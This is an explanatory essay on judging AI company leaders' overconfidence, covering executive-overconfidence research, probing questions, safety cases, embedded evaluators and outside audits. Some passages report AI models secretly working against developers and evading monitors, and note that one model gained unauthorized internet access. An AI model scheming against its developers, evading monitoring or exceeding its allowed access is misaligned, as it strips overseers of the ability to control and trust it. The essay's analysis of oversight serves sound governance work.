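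These answers are fairly good, but they don't establish that the measure identifies a lasting trait. In *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek followed 35 chief executives who had each run two companies. The measure classed 57% of them as overconfident at one company but not at the other. Chance alone would produce a mismatch at most half the time. Executives tended to keep their options at companies with good prospects and exercise them at companies with poor ones.

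Bayat and colleagues mostly tested a rougher version of the measure, which estimates the average value of all an executive's options. Few executives stay at two companies long enough to show whether they hold their options until the final year at both. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the rougher version, which many other researchers have used.

Different measures of overconfidence also give different results. The press and option measures correlated at only about 0.1. *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?* (Hill, Kern and White, 2014) compared seven measures for 94 chief executives and found that only 6 of the 21 correlations between them were statistically significant. The strongest was between the value of unused options and the company's recent share performance. Options become more valuable when shares rise, so a researcher could easily mistake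 a company's success for its chief executive's overconfidence.

Even a perfect version of this measure would show only what an AI leader thinks about her company's value. She could be right that the shares will rise but wrong that the systems are safe. Taking a risk oneself is evidence of sincerity, but not of good judgement. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Thomas Midgley Jr., an engineer who gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe.

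### Questions to ask a leader

People who can meet a leader, or require written answers from her, can examine her reasoning directly. The table lists six questions they can ask, none of which comes from a validated test.

| Question | Worrying answer | What it may point to | Innocent cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What result would make you stop, and who would decide? | "We would stop if it became unsafe." | Overprecision | She has written conditions but can't disclose them. |
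| How could this fail in a way that nobody has raised with you? | She repeats familiar criticisms or describes how the system should work. | Overestimation | Her lawyers have told her not to speculate. |
| What is your plan for the hardest step? | She describes the easier steps, or one idea that would remove the hard one. | Overestimation | The step is an open research problem, and she says so. |
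| Can you state your strongest critic's argument so that the critic accepts it? | The critic doesn't recognize it. | Overplacement | The critic has never set the argument out clearly. |
| Where does your estimate of the risk come from? | She offers a number to reassure people but can't explain it. | Overprecision | No good data exist, and an interviewer insisted on a number. |
| What do you do more safely than your rivals, and could their engineers check it? | "We care more." | Overplacement | The evidence is confidential. |

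Asking a leader what result would make her stop tests for overprecision, because if she can't think of one, she is treating her belief as almost certain. Asking her to explain a critic's argument can help detect overplacement. If she rejects the argument without understanding it, she is rating her own judgement above the critic's without good grounds.

It is best to ask the open questions first. In MIRI's dialogue about the drone company, Coral wants to know whether Topaz worries about failures without being prompted. Once the press began speculating about drones going rogue, Topaz told his investors that he was very concerned and had held many long conversations about it over lunch, so an investor who asked whether he took safety seriously would have got a reassuring answer.

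Specific questions can then test whether the concern has affected the design. Coral asks whether the company could repay every customer if it lost everything its drones carried in a day, and whether it checks paper receipts daily to notice a theft in time. The answer to both is no. A board member at an AI company could ask how long an agent could misbehave before anyone noticed, and when the company last tested that.

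The question about the critic is best answered in writing. The leader writes a page setting out the critic's argument, and the critic marks any errors. If the critic rejects every version, a neutral expert can compare the page with the critic's published work. A poor summary isn't always the leader's fault, as Goertzel's trouble with his opponents' argument suggests.

Most of the innocent causes can be checked too. A board member can ask to read the confidential stopping conditions and can ask the head of safety the same questions separately. A funder can ask for written answers before paying. An employee can compare the public answers with what happens at work, and a regulator can ask every company the same questions.

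### How much one sign shows

Suppose a board member thinks there is a 60% chance that a leader is overconfident. She notices a sign that appears in 80% of overconfident leaders and 50% of well-calibrated ones (these figures are invented). The probability becomes

(0.6 × 0.8)/(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5),

which is about 71%. The sign is common among overconfident leaders, but it is common among the others too, so it barely changes the estimate. A good answer would change it more, lowering the probability to about 38%, because only one overconfident leader in five would give one.

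If the leader shows four such signs and they are independent, the probability rises to about 91%. But one cause could easily produce all four. For example, a leader whose lawyers have told her to say as little as possible will give a vague answer to every question. If the four signs always appear together, seeing all of them is no more informative than seeing one, and the probability stays at 71%.

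### Tone, hindsight and disagreement

Tone is an even weaker sign, partly because leaders have a reason to sound confident when they promote their projects. In 55% of the articles that Malmendier and Tate counted as describing a confident executive, the executive was the one expressing the confidence. Wayne Huizenga, who ran the video-rental chain Blockbuster, was slow to exercise his stock options. The press described him as optimistic twice and as conservative once, in an article about his ambitious plan to turn the chain into an entertainment company.

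Outcomes can also distort these descriptions. About a fifth of the articles on confident executives called their confidence high or excessive, but many of those followed a big decision that had gone badly, so Malmendier and Tate left them out of the analysis. When the internet company AOL announced its merger with Time Warner in 2000, one report said the two businesses complemented each other "impeccably". After the merged company wrote off $54 billion, commentators blamed the "hubris" of AOL's head, Steve Case.

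A board member reviewing an accident should start with what the leader wrote before it happened. She can also ask herself what she would have thought of the same decision if it had worked.

Disagreement alone doesn't show who is overconfident. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% will naturally suspect a leader who puts it at 5%, but two people with different information can both be well calibrated. A fair judge puts the same six questions, adapted as needed, to a critic she agrees with. If she accepts a vague plan or an unexplained number from the critic, she should not hold the same thing against the leader.

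### Safety cases

Examining a safety case would be better than guessing what a leader really believes. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries already use them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to show why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

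When a leader makes specific claims, a reader can challenge those instead of the leader's character. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, assess four claims about whether its models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists them: training didn't reward such behaviour, strong tests don't bring it out, models haven't attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

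These four claims aren't independent. If monitors can't detect the behaviour, it means little that nobody has seen it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted it. If monitoring would catch 90% of such models, a clean record lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch only 20%, a clean record lowers the chance to about 8%. A leader who is equally sure of all four claims may not have noticed how much depends on the last one.

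An AI company usually writes its own safety case and has its own people review it. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reported to the company's leaders and a board committee, Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, and Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Internal reviewers can see a great deal, and a board can stop a release. But most of these reviewers belong to the organization whose confidence is in question, and some may owe their jobs to its leader.

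Companies have only partly adopted the practice. OpenAI published a post on safety cases for training in September 2026, and in November it said the outside assessments complement its safety cases. An outsider can still judge only the parts a company chooses to show. The writer of a safety case can also fall into ideal-plus-corrections reasoning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic has done more to keep that promise. METR has six evaluators at Anthropic, but they can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and they need special approval to see the models' design, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much from a report, it can say so publicly without revealing the contents.

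Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators choose a bank's examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself. Anthropic also chose its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

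Apollo has a team of six assessing OpenAI for four months, and METR, Transluce and Goodfire are carrying out other assessments there. Apollo receives selected models, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say that OpenAI refused to. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He seems right, since Apollo gets less access than an employee would have.

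Evaluators' right to publish matters because an outsider learns something from a report that finds no problem only if the evaluators could have published an unfavourable one. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that evaluators would find such a flaw 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they are free to publish and report no flaw, her estimate should fall to about 15%. If the company can block every unfavourable report, she learns nothing from their silence, and her estimate should stay at 30%.

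Unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

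Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, evaluators can learn less from employees who think they could be fired for talking to them.

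METR's right to publish lets it warn the public, but Anthropic still decides whether to continue. A board could give the evaluators more influence by tying a stopping condition to their findings.

### Outside audits

In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose who does the work. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits under state law, so a company can't simply drop them when they become inconvenient.

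A legal duty doesn't guarantee a useful audit, though. If a company picks and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own safety policy, an overconfident leader can pass by following a weak policy. Even a bad report won't stop a release unless a regulator, court or board acts on it. It is too early to know whether the Illinois audits will catch much that embedded evaluators would miss.

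The science of evaluation limits every kind of outside review. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. An auditor can therefore confirm more reliably that a company ran the tests it promised than that its system is safe. This check is still useful, because a leader who overrates her company's discipline may not know that staff skipped some tests.

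### Public forecasts and bets

Outsiders can also ask a leader to make public forecasts with probabilities and ranges. Malmendier and Tate describe a survey that ran for ten years and asked chief financial officers in the United States for ranges that should have contained the stock market's return 80% of the time. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time. Comparing forecasts with outcomes in this way gives much more direct evidence of overprecision than stock options can.

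Other researchers have counted how often a company's earnings forecasts turned out too high. Malmendier and Tate warn that one high forecast may be bad luck, so researchers should look for repeated errors in the same direction. AI companies could publish similar forecasts about their own safety, but their leaders seldom give numbers.

Someone who bets on a forecast loses money if it is wrong. A person who is 95% sure of a claim should be willing to risk $10,000 to win $1,000, since she expects to gain $450 on average. The two sides can agree beforehand on a neutral judge and choose a question that public evidence can settle. But these sums mean little to a billionaire, and a leader may refuse to bet for legal reasons. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI would kill everyone, and a bet gives the other side no power to stop a project.

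Forecasts of small safety failures are more useful for judging overconfidence than forecasts of catastrophe. In August 2026, for example, a board could have asked OpenAI's leaders for the probability that one of its models would gain unauthorized internet access by the end of September. One of them did, so a leader who had said 5% would have received a Brier penalty of about 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. After a year of monthly forecasts, the board would have some evidence of how far to trust that leader's confidence.
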